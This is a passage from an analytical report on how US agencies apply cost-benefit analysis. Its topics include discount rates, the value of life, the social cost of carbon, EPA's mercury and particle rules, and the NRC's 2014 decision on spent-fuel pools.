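President Trump widened this difference in January 2025 with an order called *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*. It requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal for every new one. For the rest of that fiscal year, the total cost of new rules, minus the savings from repeals, had to be well below zero. From fiscal year 2026, the budget director sets a cost limit for each agency, which the agency may exceed only if a law requires it or the director agrees. A February 2025 order also brought most independent agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, under OIRA review.

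A limit on costs, unlike a cost-benefit test, doesn't count benefits. Suppose an agency wants a safety rule that would cost $100 million and prevent $500 million of harm a year. To offset the cost, the agency repeals old rules that cost $120 million and prevented $600 million of harm a year. Total costs fall by $20 million, so the exchange satisfies the limit. But harm rises by $100 million, so the public is $80 million a year worse off.

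The exchange would be worthwhile if the old rules had prevented only $50 million of harm. Supporters of such limits expect agencies to look for obsolete rules like these, and an agency that wants to protect the public has good reason to. But it can find them only by estimating the benefits of its existing rules, and the administration has waived that step for rules that agencies consider unlawful. In October 2025 OIRA also set itself a normal maximum of 28 days to review deregulatory proposals, compared with the usual 90.

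The limit can also stop a rule that passes every other test. If an agency has already used up its cost allowance, even a very large estimate of lives saved does not increase it.

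## How much does the answer depend on what is counted and at what price?

An agency can often reverse the result of an analysis by changing how it prices the effects, even if nobody disputes what the effects are. Prices matter most when the harm is decades away, falls on other countries or has no agreed monetary value. They matter much less when benefits and costs differ by a factor of ten or more. In the United States, the President's budget office sets many of the pricing rules, and presidents have repeatedly changed the most contested ones since 2017.

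### The discount rate

Suppose a project will cause $1 billion of damage at some future date. Its present value depends on the date and the discount rate:

| Discount rate | Damage in 10 years | Damage in 50 years | Damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $820m | $372m | $138m |
| 3% | $744m | $228m | $52m |
| 7% | $508m | $34m | $1.2m |

A safeguard that costs $100 million today and prevents the damage in 50 years is worth much more than it costs at a discount rate of 2 or 3 percent, but only about a third of its cost at 7 percent.

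In 2003 the budget office told agencies, in its guide to regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, to show results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. The lower rate was roughly what savers had earned on government bonds, and the higher one was the return on private investment before tax. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a default of 2 percent, falling to 1.1 percent for very distant effects, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Xie's *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* notes that the draft had proposed 1.7 percent. Raising the rate from 1.7 to 2 percent lowered the present value of a harm 50 years away by 14 percent.

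President Trump ordered the 2003 guide restored in January 2025. OMB uses only the 7 percent discount rate for its running total of costs under his deregulation order. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, OMB's guidance, gives simplicity and clarity as the reasons.

Economists disagree about how good the 2023 revision was. EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data, says in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that the 2 percent rate has wide support among experts. Blomquist summarised the nine official peer reviews and concluded that most reviewers thought several of the revision's controversial changes were ill-advised.

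The argument for 7 percent is that $34 million invested at that rate would grow to $1 billion in 50 years, enough to pay for the damage. But this helps the victims only if somebody sets the money aside for them and keeps it invested. The rate is therefore easier to defend for a short project that displaces private investment than for harm to people not yet born.

Uncertainty about the right discount rate is also a reason to use a lower one for distant effects. If 1 percent and 7 percent are equally likely to be correct, a dollar of harm in 50 years is worth either 61 cents or 3 cents today. The average is 32 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 2.3 percent, not 4 percent, the average of the two rates. Over longer periods, the equivalent rate falls towards 1 percent.

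The choice of discount rate can matter even for ordinary equipment. In January 2026 EPA relaxed a pollution limit for certain large, efficient gas turbines, which cost more to build but burn less fuel over 30 years. EPA (2026) estimated the net savings at $53 million to $106 million with a 3 percent discount rate, and $21.5 million to $43 million with a 7 percent rate.

### The price of a life

Each US agency chooses its own value of a statistical life, mostly from studies of the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. The transport department set its value at $9.6 million for 2015 and instructed analysts to test results at $5.4 million and $13.4 million as well. When lives saved are counted, the flood barrier's benefit-cost ratio is 0.93 at $5.4 million per life and 1.23 at $13.4 million. The barrier breaks even at about $7.2 million.

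Even across a range this wide, the choice of value changes the result only in close cases. EPA's ban on asbestos pipe would have cost at least $43 million per life saved, so it failed the cost-benefit test at every value in the range. EPA's 2024 standard for fine particles (PM2.5), which are specks of soot and other matter small enough to lodge deep in the lungs, passed at every value. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026) reports that EPA estimated the standard would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent. At $10 million a life, preventing 4,500 deaths would alone be worth $45 billion.

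Analysts also have to decide whether every death counts equally. Air pollution mostly kills older people, who lose fewer years of life. In a 2002 alternative estimate for an air pollution bill, EPA valued people over 70 at 37 percent less than younger adults. It abandoned the adjustment the next year after groups representing older people protested. Counting years of life is defensible, but so is counting deaths, since older people don't appear to value their safety in proportion to the years they have left.

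### The price of carbon and the national boundary

The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in today's money, from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Economists calculate it by modelling how the extra ton warms the climate, how that warming affects harvests, health and property over the next few centuries, and how much those losses are worth now. From 2010 to 2017, and again from 2021, a group of federal agencies set a common value.

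The main official values for a ton emitted in 2020, in approximately 2020 prices, were:

| Year set | Value per ton | Damage counted | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $32 | Worldwide | 3% |
| 2013 | $51 | Worldwide | 3% |
| 2017 | $1 to $7 | United States only | 7% and 3% |
| 2021 | $51 | Worldwide | 3% |
| 2023 (EPA) | $190 | Worldwide | 2% |
| 2025 | None | – | – |

New research explains part of the rise to $190. At a discount rate of 2.5 percent, the older models gave $76 and EPA's newer ones gave $120. The rest of the rise comes from the choice of discount rate. EPA's estimates ranged from $120 at 2.5 percent to $340 at 1.5 percent.

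The fall in the US social cost of carbon in 2017 came mainly from leaving out damage to other countries, which cut the value by a factor of about seven at the same 3 percent discount rate. Supporters of counting only domestic damage argue that Americans pay for American rules, so the analysis should measure what Americans receive. Opponents argue that each country suffers from the others' emissions, so if all of them ignored foreign damage, all would do too little. Foreign losses also affect Americans through trade and migration, which a simple domestic share misses. Either approach is defensible if the agency reports the domestic and global results separately. The same question arises within a country, since US nuclear regulators have normally counted accident damage only within 50 miles of the plant.

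The Clean Power Plan, President Obama's 2015 rule on carbon dioxide from power stations, shows how much the price could matter. EPA estimated that in 2030 the plan would cost up to $8.4 billion and cut emissions by about 376 million metric tons. At the official price for that year, the cut was worth $20 billion. At $7 a ton, it would have been worth only $2.6 billion. The plan's climate benefits covered its cost at any price above $22 a ton, which is between the official values under the two presidents.

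Lowering the carbon price was not enough to make the plan fail a cost-benefit test, because EPA had also counted $14 billion to $34 billion in health benefits from cleaner air. When the first Trump administration proposed to repeal the plan in 2017, it used the domestic carbon price and added calculations that gave no value to reducing fine particles below the national standard. With both changes, the estimated benefits of repeal could exceed its costs.

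In May 2025 the White House stopped setting a carbon price. Clark (2025), the acting head of OIRA, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that they would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Where a law requires agencies to consider emissions, he told them to do the minimum and count only domestic effects unless the law demands more. Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the guidance revoked the $190 figure.

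Clark argued that the estimates were too uncertain, citing doubts about future growth, population, technology and discount rates, and about whether human emissions were changing the climate. The last doubt contradicts a very strong scientific consensus. The other uncertainties are real, but they support a wide range of values. Leaving carbon out of the total amounts to pricing it at zero, which is lower than every earlier official estimate.

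### Side benefits and the mercury rule

A measure aimed at one hazard often reduces another. The analyst must decide whether to count this second effect, usually called a co-benefit. The best-known dispute over co-benefits concerns EPA's 2012 limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from coal- and oil-fired power stations.

Mercury settles in lakes and rivers, where microbes convert it into a form that builds up in fish. Pregnant women who eat the fish may have children with slightly lower IQs. EPA put a dollar value on only this effect of mercury, and only for families who ate freshwater fish caught by recreational anglers. It valued the rule's mercury benefits at $4 million to $6 million a year, against a cost of $9.6 billion. But the equipment that removes mercury and other toxic metals also removes fine particles and the sulphur dioxide that forms them. Including those reductions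 raised the total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year. Counting these side benefits therefore changed the result from costs more than a thousand times the benefits to benefits at least 3.8 times the costs.

The law required EPA to regulate these pollutants from power stations if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". EPA made that finding without considering cost. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that EPA should have considered cost, but it did not decide whether side benefits could count. Most power stations had already installed the equipment or were about to, so the ruling saved them little money.

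The agency then changed its position with each administration. In 2016 it found that regulation was appropriate even after considering cost. In 2020, under President Trump, it reversed the finding by comparing the cost with the $4 million to $6 million in direct benefits, although it left the limits in force. The Biden administration restored the finding in 2023. By then EPA had also concluded that its original cost estimate was billions of dollars a year too high.

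Excluding side benefits is hard to defend in a calculation that is supposed to cover all gains and losses. Preventing a fatal heart attack is just as valuable when the rule responsible was written to control mercury. Courts also expect agencies to count side harms, as when judges faulted EPA for ignoring the dangers of asbestos substitutes. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reject the idea of a separate category of co-benefits for this reason.

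Critics of the mercury rule have two reasonable concerns. A rule aimed directly at fine particles might achieve the same health gains more cheaply, so EPA should compare the two. States might also have to reduce the particles anyway under another law, in which case those gains should not be counted as benefits of the mercury rule. Analysts can address both concerns by examining alternatives and choosing the baseline carefully, without setting the side benefits to zero. Whether Congress allowed EPA to justify a mercury rule by its effect on particles is a separate, legal question.

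### The baseline

The agency normally chooses its own baseline, and updating it by a few years can change the result greatly. In 2017 EPA estimated that repealing the Clean Power Plan would save billions of dollars a year. By 2019 it had concluded that repeal would probably have no effect on costs or emissions, because cheap gas and renewable energy were already replacing coal. The Supreme Court had suspended the plan in 2016, so power companies made these changes without it.

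More recently, EPA has had to choose a baseline while repealing several rules at once. In 2024 it tightened the mercury rule. It set stricter limits on toxic metals, set a stricter mercury limit for plants burning lignite (a low-grade coal) and required continuous emissions monitoring. It repealed these amendments in February 2026. The baseline in EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026) keeps the amendments but leaves out other rules the agency was reconsidering or repealing, including carbon limits for power stations.

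This is reasonable if those other rules disappear. If they survive, some coal plants might close or run less anyway, and repealing the mercury amendments would save less money and cause less pollution. A government that repeals ten connected rules should also analyse them together, because ten separate studies can each treat the other nine as already gone. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, covers several repeals and estimates that ending the standards for cars and power stations will cause about $780 billion in harm from air pollution, on top of the lost climate benefits.

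### Harm without a number

EPA described the possible health and environmental harm from the mercury repeal in words but put no dollar value on it. It expected mercury emissions to rise by about 1,500 pounds a year by 2035, or 23 percent, along with small increases in arsenic, lead and other metals. The net benefit it reported, $670 million over ten years at a 3 percent discount rate or $490 million at 7 percent, consists only of the industry's savings on compliance.

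Even the savings depend on what EPA counts. The $670 million includes transfers, such as changes in taxes, which move money from one group to another without saving labour, fuel or equipment. Excluding them reduces the figure to $370 million. In a fact sheet, EPA (2026) said Americans would see the $670 million in lower prices for heating, transport and other goods, but in its analysis it projected a 0.0 percent change in retail electricity prices.

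Including the missing health values might have changed the result. In its 2024 analysis of the same amendments, EPA valued their health and climate benefits at about $430 million, or roughly $500 million in the 2026 study's prices. If that estimate still holds, the repeal produces a net gain if it saves $670 million but a net loss if it saves $370 million. EPA also estimated in 2024 that the amendments would cost $860 million, so it had to argue that benefits it could not price, including less mercury, made up the difference.

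The repeal followed a general change in EPA's policy on fine particles (PM2.5) and ozone, a gas that irritates the lungs. EPA announced the change in its January 2026 analysis of the turbine rule, writing that it "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". It would still estimate emissions, but would not price their effects until it was confident enough in its models. The change matters well beyond power stations, because these two pollutants have accounted for most of the priced benefits of all federal regulation. An internal email described in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) applied the new language to all proposals from the agency's air office.

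An EPA spokesperson told reporters that not pricing the harm did not mean ignoring it. According to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), the agency said it would resume pricing the harm once updated models met "rigorous" standards. But in the mercury repeal, EPA left out more than prices. It modelled how particle and ozone levels would change across the country but did not estimate how many people would become ill or die as a result. A reader who wanted to replace the official value of a life with another would have no number of deaths to multiply by the new value.

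EPA's main reason is that its earlier single figures gave a false sense of precision. The leading studies of deaths from fine particles sometimes differ by a factor of two or more, and the effects are harder to measure now that the air is cleaner. The agency also objects to using an average benefit per ton of pollution, since a ton emitted near a city harms more people than one emitted in a desert.

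The last objection is sound for rules that use the shortcut, but the mercury repeal had detailed air quality modelling. On precision, Hubbell and Krupnick point out that EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades. Hubbell led the team that built the agency's software for these estimates, so he is defending his own work, but outside panels had repeatedly endorsed the methods. In 2024, EPA's science advisers asked for a single pooled estimate of deaths with a range around it, which would have addressed the problem without removing the estimate.

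EPA has not applied the same standard to costs. In the turbine analysis, it lacked data on the cheaper controls that many smaller turbines would use, so it published a figure based on the cost of a different system and acknowledged that the figure was probably too high. It also predicted 30 years of fuel savings using an assumed gas price. Richard Revesz, a former head of OIRA, said in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits are easier to ignore when only the costs have a dollar figure.

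Some effects lack the data for a credible price, and those of the mercury amendments may be an example. EPA argued that the change in emissions was too small to usefully estimate the effect on people who eat fish, and that an earlier study had found low risks even for people living on fish caught near lignite plants. These arguments give reason to expect the harm to be small, but they don't apply to fine particles, for which researchers have far better evidence.

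### Can rules on pricing prevent manipulation?

Some critics think these choices make cost-benefit analysis empty. In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue that pricing lives and nature hides political judgements behind apparently objective numbers, and that discounting makes serious future harm look trivial. The carbon price is a good example, because officials moved it from $51 to as little as $1, then to $190, and then removed it, far faster than the evidence about the climate changed.

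Defenders of the method reply that governments can limit the freedom to choose values, for example by fixing the main ones in advance for every agency, as Britain's Treasury does with the discount rate. An official who wants a particular road or rule then can't pick a convenient rate for it. This makes it harder to manipulate the analysis of individual projects, but it doesn't restrain the people who set the values. When a new US administration changes the carbon price, it shifts every later analysis in the same direction.

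In a sensitivity analysis, analysts repeat the calculation with other plausible values and publish all the results. Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, says in Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that EPA could give a range to show its uncertainty about fine particles, as it had before. A range shows readers whether a disputed value matters. It is less useful when the results run from a large loss to a large gain, as they did for the Clean Power Plan's climate benefits, because officials can quote whichever end they prefer.

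Break-even analysis finds the value at which benefits equal costs, so that readers can judge whether the true value is likely to be higher or lower. Circular A-4 recommends it for effects that analysts can't price. For the 2024 particle standard, EPA's highest estimate of the benefits would have to be 77 times too large before costs exceeded benefits. A dispute about whether one study overstates deaths by a factor of two would not change that result.

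The same method would have made the mercury repeal easier to judge. The repeal saves $78 million a year, or $43 million without transfers. At about $13 million per life in current prices, it breaks even if it causes roughly six extra deaths a year, or three without transfers, before counting illness or climate damage. EPA already had the air quality results it needed to estimate whether the repeal would cause more or fewer deaths than that.

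Courts can sometimes force an agency to include a value it left out. The judges who faulted the fuel economy standards for light trucks in 2007 accepted that the value of cutting carbon emissions was uncertain, but said it was certainly not zero. In 2020 a federal judge struck down the repeal of a rule on methane leaks, partly because the Interior Department had counted only domestic climate damage. Clark anticipated more such rulings. In his guidance, he told agencies to ask the Justice Department whether they could decline to follow any appeals court precedent requiring them to price emissions.

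## What happened when nuclear safeguards had to pass a cost-benefit test?

In 2014 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided not to make power companies thin out their crowded pools of used reactor fuel. Its staff had estimated that the work would cost seven or eight times as much as the harm it would prevent. A few changes to the standard assumptions raised the estimated benefits close to the cost or above it, and the commissioners had those figures when they voted. A year earlier, the same five commissioners had ordered stronger vents at about 30 reactors, partly for reasons that nobody had expressed in dollars.

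### The two hurdles

The NRC has two main ways to impose a new requirement on a plant that already has a licence. If the commissioners consider the change necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, its cost doesn't matter. Any other requirement must make a substantial difference to safety, and its benefits must justify its cost, a standard that Commissioner William Ostendorff described in 2014 as a "cost-justified substantial safety increase". As with the asbestos ban, the hazard continues while the regulator decides whether the safeguard passes the test.

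To judge whether a gain would be substantial, NRC staff use two numerical health goals that the agency drew up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. *Staff Evaluation and Recommendation for Japan Lessons-Learned Tier 3 Issue* (2013), from the NRC's expert Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, explains them. Under the first goal, a neighbour's risk of prompt death from a nuclear accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other causes. For people within a mile of the plant, that limit is 5 in 10 million a year. The second goal applies the same percentage to cancer. About 1.84 in every 1,000 Americans die of cancer each year, so the annual risk of cancer death from the plant should stay below 1.84 in a million.

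If the risk is already far below both goals, staff conclude that no further safeguard could make a substantial difference, and they normally stop without comparing costs and benefits.

### Estimating a fire that has never happened

No spent-fuel pool has ever caught fire after losing its water, so engineers can't estimate the frequency of such fires from records. Instead they use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a chain of events, estimates the chance of each event given the ones before it, and multiplies those chances. The NRC published the first large assessment of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. Its staff used the same method on a smaller scale in a 2013 study of a pool at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. They considered an earthquake expected once in 60,000 years and estimated a 10 percent chance that it would make the pool leak. The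 fuel would be hot enough to burn without water for only about 8 percent of the time between refuellings. Multiplying these three figures gives a chance of fire of about 1.3 in 10 million a year, close to the 1.2 in 10 million that staff calculated in detail.

That figure assumes workers fail to refill the pool or spray the fuel. With the emergency pumps and hoses that plants must keep, the frequency falls to about 6 in a billion. Staff repeat the calculation for other causes, such as a crane dropping a heavy cask, and add up the results. Any cause they leave out counts as having no chance of happening.

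### The crowded pools

Nuclear fuel stays hot for years after it leaves a reactor, so plants keep it in pools of water that carry the heat away. Designers expected each pool to hold one or two reactor cores' worth of fuel before companies sent it for reprocessing. The United States never reprocessed commercial fuel on a large scale and has not opened a permanent repository, so companies installed racks that packed the fuel closer together, increasing some pools' capacity about fivefold. If a pool drained, the zirconium tubes around the newest fuel could ignite, and the fire would release caesium-137, which can make land uninhabitable for decades.

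The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan came close to causing such a fire. The water in one pool was boiling away, and for weeks the operator pumped in less than it thought. In *Reducing the Danger from Fires in Spent Fuel Pools*, von Hippel and Schoeppner write that the fuel stayed covered only because water also leaked in from the flooded well above the neighbouring reactor. They calculated that a fire starting in April, with the wind mostly blowing out to sea, would have forced 1.6 million people to move. A fire in March, with the wind blowing towards Tokyo, could have forced as many as 35 million to move, but for a fire to start that early, the pool would also have had to leak.

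NRC staff then asked whether American plants should move all fuel older than five years from pools into dry casks, which are sealed containers cooled by air. Their new argument for doing so was that hot zirconium and steam in a crowded pool could produce enough hydrogen to blow the building apart, releasing 40 to 75 percent of the caesium. Staff expected a less crowded pool to produce less hydrogen, so the building would probably survive and only about 3 percent would escape.

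### The base case and the cases that reversed it

The proposal failed the first test by a wide margin. Staff expected no early deaths near the plants and estimated the yearly risk of fatal cancer for someone living within ten miles at 1.5 in 100 million, less than 1 percent of the goal. They concluded that casks would improve safety only slightly, but compared costs and benefits anyway to give the commissioners more information.

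Their base case used a 7 percent discount rate and counted effects only within 50 miles. It priced radiation at $2,000 per person-rem, a unit of total dose. A thousand people who each receive a thousandth of a rem together receive one person-rem. The figures for each pool, from NRC's *Correction Notice* (2013), were:

| Type of pool | Number | Cost | Benefit, base case | Benefit, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
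| Boiling-water reactors with raised pools | 31 | $52m | $7m | $73m |
| Other reactors with their own pool | 49 | $51m | $6.4m | $77m |
| Pools shared by two reactors | 10 | $46m | $7.3m | $120m |
| New reactors under construction | 4 | $17m | $4.6m | $34m |

For the high estimates, staff used the earthquake risk of the most exposed plant in each group and assumed that pools would leak more easily. Benefits then exceeded costs for every group at every discount rate they tried.

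Less extreme changes also made a large difference. The National Academies' *Expedited Transfer of Spent Fuel from Pools to Dry Casks* (2016) reports that when staff counted effects beyond 50 miles and raised the price of radiation to $4,000, average benefits rose from about 13 percent of the cost to about 80 percent. Casks became worthwhile for the shared pools and the new reactors. Also lowering the discount rate to 2 percent would increase benefits at existing plants by about 70 percent while barely changing the cost, so the average pool would pass the cost-benefit test.

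All three base-case values came from official guidance. The 50-mile limit is the hardest to defend, because the NRC had chosen it for reactor accidents, and a fire in a crowded pool would spread far more caesium. Brian Wagner of the NRC's research staff formally dissented. His objections appear in *Expedited Transfer of Spent Fuel From Reactor Storage Pools* (2014), a letter from 33 environmental organizations urging the commissioners to require the casks. He wrote that the limit could shrink the calculated harm by nearly a factor of ten and called it "arbitrary and technically indefensible".

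Staff replied that the base case already favoured the casks. They had assumed, for example, that every severe earthquake would cut off the plant's power. They also assumed that workers would always fail to save a crowded pool but would succeed 95 percent of the time with a thinned-out one. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called this difference unjustified, since pumps work equally well in either pool. That assumption alone made releases from crowded pools 19 times as frequent. The base case therefore contained large errors in both directions, and nobody had shown that they cancelled out.

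### Four million people, or half a person a year

The worst case in the Peach Bottom study was a fire in a crowded spent-fuel pool that workers tried and failed to prevent. On average, it would displace 4.1 million people and make 9,400 square miles at least temporarily uninhabitable. By comparison, the Fukushima accident forced about 88,000 people to leave. Multiplying 4.1 million by the fire's yearly frequency of 1.2 in 10 million gives an expected 0.49 displaced people a year.

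That number is correct as an expected value, but it is the same for a plant that displaces one person every two years and for one that might empty several cities at once. A region can easily rehouse one person, but it might take decades to recover from the displacement of four million. The estimate for the first plant could also be based on experience, while the estimate for the second depends on an earthquake model and several judgements. The National Academies therefore recommended publishing the scenarios with their frequencies and consequences shown separately, as well as the product of the two.

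The NRC's health goals capture even less of the harm from such a disaster. If the Peach Bottom pool burned, someone living within ten miles would have only about a 4.4 in 10,000 chance of dying of cancer as a result, because the authorities would move people out before they received large doses. For the yearly risk to reach the NRC's cancer goal, each pool would have to burn about once every 240 years. With 90 pools, there would be a fire somewhere in the country every two or three years. A safeguard that mainly prevents mass relocation can hardly pass a screen that counts only deaths among people living near the plant.

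### The vote and the option nobody analysed

The commissioners sided with their staff by four votes to one (Dillon 2014, *NRC Decides Against Expedited Transfer of SNF to Dry Casks*). Their formal decision ended both the proposal and general studies of the question (Bavol 2014, *Staff Requirements*).

The dissenter was the chairman, Allison Macfarlane, a geologist who had criticised long-term pool storage before her appointment. In *Chairman Macfarlane's Comments on COMSECY-13-0030*, she argued that staff had looked at too few causes of accidents and too few remedies. She didn't think that multiplying harm by frequency could fully account for a disaster of this size. But she doubted that the industry could move so much fuel in five years, and wanted staff to study a slower transfer.

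William Magwood voted with the majority but conceded that the staff's analysis was "not wholly unassailable", because a pool fire could affect a much wider area than the accidents for which the NRC had designed its method. He relied instead on the health goals, the first hurdle, which he said were enough to justify the decision. But those goals have the same weakness, because they cover only people near the plant.

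Staff also did not estimate the costs and benefits of a much cheaper remedy, rearranging the fuel, which requires no new casks, because the Commission had told them not to analyse measures unlikely to bring a substantial safety gain. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, plants have had to place each hot fuel assembly among four cooler ones, which absorb some of its heat. In one calculation for Peach Bottom, fuel in this pattern caught fire after 40 hours and released 42 percent of the caesium. With eight cooler assemblies around each hot one, nothing escaped in the first 72 hours. Staff planned to tell companies about this option and let them decide whether to use it.

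Magwood pointed out that the Commission had imposed the four-assembly pattern as a matter of adequate protection, without a cost test. He thought it might well have required the eight-assembly pattern at many plants if it had known about the eight-assembly result then. A low-cost measure could have become compulsory in the years after the attacks but had little chance in 2014, because by then it would have had to pass a cost test.

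Donald Helton, another staff member who dissented, agreed that the evidence didn't support ordering casks at every plant. But by his rough calculation, they could be worth their cost at many plants, and he wanted staff to keep checking individual sites. His position fits the figures better than closing the question does, because the estimated benefits ranged from far below the cost to well above it.

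### How likely would a fire have to be?

After the vote, other researchers argued that staff had also underestimated the damage from a fire. Staff had put the avoidable loss at $125 billion in the base case, and at about $700 billion when they included effects beyond 50 miles and the higher radiation price. Von Hippel and Schoeppner (2017), in *Economic Losses From a Fire in a Dense-Packed U.S. Spent Fuel Pool*, put it at about $2 trillion. They also included the wider area, but assumed that people would be relocated at the lower contamination level used after Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that cleaning up the land would take at least four years instead of the one year staff had assumed.

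The cost of preventing this loss is about $50 million for each pool. Critics often quote it as a cost per reactor, which is close because most reactors have their own pool. If the casks protect a pool for 20 years and nobody discounts the later years, they are worth buying when:

yearly chance of a fire × 20 × avoided loss > $50 million

| Avoided loss per fire | Break-even chance of a fire, per pool per year |
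|---|---|
| $125 billion | 1 in 50,000 |
| $700 billion | 1 in 280,000 |
| $2 trillion | 1 in 800,000 |

For pools that workers fail to save, the staff's estimates of the release frequency ranged from about 1 in 1.35 million a year to 1 in 35,000, with a base-case average of about 1 in 230,000. If a release caused a $2 trillion loss, the casks would easily pass the cost-benefit test at the average frequency. They would still pass with the 7 percent discount rate, which raises the break-even frequency to about 1 in 430,000.

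The casks fail the cost-benefit test, however, if the pumps and hoses usually work. If workers save a crowded pool 95 percent of the time, as staff assumed they would a less crowded one, the average frequency falls to about 1 in 4.4 million a year. The expected saving over 20 years is then about $9 million, even if an accident would cause a loss of $2 trillion. The case for the casks therefore depends less on the dollar value placed on radiation exposure than on whether people could reach the pool after an earthquake that had wrecked roads, cut off power and perhaps damaged the reactor next to it. A staff study of human error suggested that workers would often fail if there was a moderate leak in the most dangerous weeks after refuelling. The study also assumed that enough staff and equipment would be available and that the reactor's core would be undamaged, but cores were damaged at Fukushima.

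The $2 trillion estimate also has weaknesses. It is for the Surry plant in Virginia, whose surrounding population is about average for an American site, and it depends on how much radiation a future government would let people live with. But even with the staff's $700 billion estimate, the break-even chance is slightly below their average frequency for unsaved pools, so a better estimate of the loss would probably not settle the question.

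### Leaving out sabotage

The National Academies panel, which included von Hippel, said the analysis was useful but not a full assessment of risk. Staff had left out the distress caused by mass relocation, one of the main harms after Fukushima, and had not assessed accidents involving the casks. Many of their inputs were deliberately extreme values, so nobody could say how uncertain the final figures were.

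The panel's most serious criticism was that staff had left out sabotage. Staff argued that existing rules gave high assurance of protection against it, and that the NRC adjusted those rules as threats changed. Ostendorff cited armed guards, physical barriers and mock attacks on each plant every three years. Magwood thought the cause of a leak would make little difference to what happened afterwards.

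The panel replied that staff had given no technical analysis to support their view of security and had been inconsistent. Staff allowed for the possibility that the emergency pumps and hoses required at every plant would fail, but not that guards and fences would. Magwood overlooked the fact that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can choose to strike in the weeks after refuelling, when the fuel is hottest.

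Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of a successful attack, but the break-even calculation shows how low it could be and still justify the casks. With a loss of $2 trillion per fire and 90 pools, the casks would be worth their cost if they prevented about one pool fire nationwide every 9,000 years. Few security experts could say with confidence whether successful attacks are rarer than that.

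### The vents

The NRC was more flexible about another lesson from Fukushima. Operators there had struggled to release steam from the thick containment structures around the reactors before the pressure damaged those structures. About 30 American reactors had similar designs. In November 2012, NRC staff recommended vents that would work during a core meltdown, with filters to trap most of the radioactive material, though they acknowledged that the benefits they could put in dollars were less than the cost.

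Staff therefore added reasons they couldn't express in dollars. Macfarlane recalled that these included uncertainty about accident frequencies, practice in other countries, and "defence in depth", the principle that several independent barriers should stand between the fuel and the public. In March 2013 the commissioners agreed to require stronger vents but sent the filters to a slower rule-making process. They ended the work on filters in 2015 without requiring them. An NRC table of past orders lists the vents as a substantial safety gain that justified the cost, based on both numbers and reasons without a dollar value.

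Macfarlane complained that staff hadn't examined the unpriced reasons for moving fuel with the same care. The comparison with the vents supports her, because many of the same reasons apply to the pools, which lack the strong containment that surrounds a reactor. But the vents cost far less than the casks and dealt with a failure that had just occurred, whereas the Fukushima pools had survived. The vent decision shows that commissioners could approve a safeguard even when its priced benefits alone didn't justify its cost. They were less willing to do so for the filters, which cost more.

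### A new dose price and new rules

The NRC calculates the dollar value of avoiding one rem of radiation exposure by multiplying the value of a statistical life by the estimated chance that one rem will cause a fatal cancer. The $2,000 figure dated from 1995. When staff analysed the casks, they already expected it to rise to between $4,000 and $5,000, and the NRC has since adopted a value slightly above $5,000.

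That change alone would not have altered the result. For boiling-water reactors with raised pools, only $1.6 million of the $7 million base-case benefit came from avoided radiation doses, and the rest was mostly avoided property damage. At $5,000 per person-rem, the total benefit is still below $10 million, while the cost is $52 million. The dollar value per person-rem matters much more once analysts count people beyond 50 miles, because most of the total dose falls there.

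An order by President Trump in May 2025 could push the estimate the other way. The order told the NRC to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose carries a proportionate risk of cancer, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. Analysts need that assumption to price every person-rem equally. If the NRC decided that very small doses were harmless, much of the benefit of protecting distant populations would disappear from its calculations, whatever price it put on a person-rem.

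The order also required a "wholesale revision" of the agency's rules, and the NRC has since proposed dozens of changes. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* describes one that would end a requirement that designers show a new reactor could withstand the impact of a large airliner. The NRC reasoned that it had never quantified the benefits when it adopted the requirement, and that the safety gain would not justify the cost for future reactors. A safeguard adopted without quantified benefits may therefore be easy to remove when a new administration requires them.

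In July 2026 the NRC proposed relaxing its rules on where companies may build reactors. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, the agency would still prefer thinly populated areas but would allow reactors in denser ones if an assessment of "societal risks and societal benefits" justified it. Such an assessment could include the harm of mass relocation, which the health goals don't count, but a large estimate of the value of electricity could outweigh that harm.

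A week earlier, the NRC had proposed replacing detailed security requirements with broader performance standards. The NRC (2026) said plants would remain strongly protected at lower cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argued that owners would be able to weaken their defences dramatically. If the NRC adopts the proposal, it must check whether the new rules protect the pools as well as the old ones did before it relies again on its 2013 reason for leaving sabotage out of the spent-fuel analysis.

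## What did risk-benefit review do to research on dangerous pathogens?

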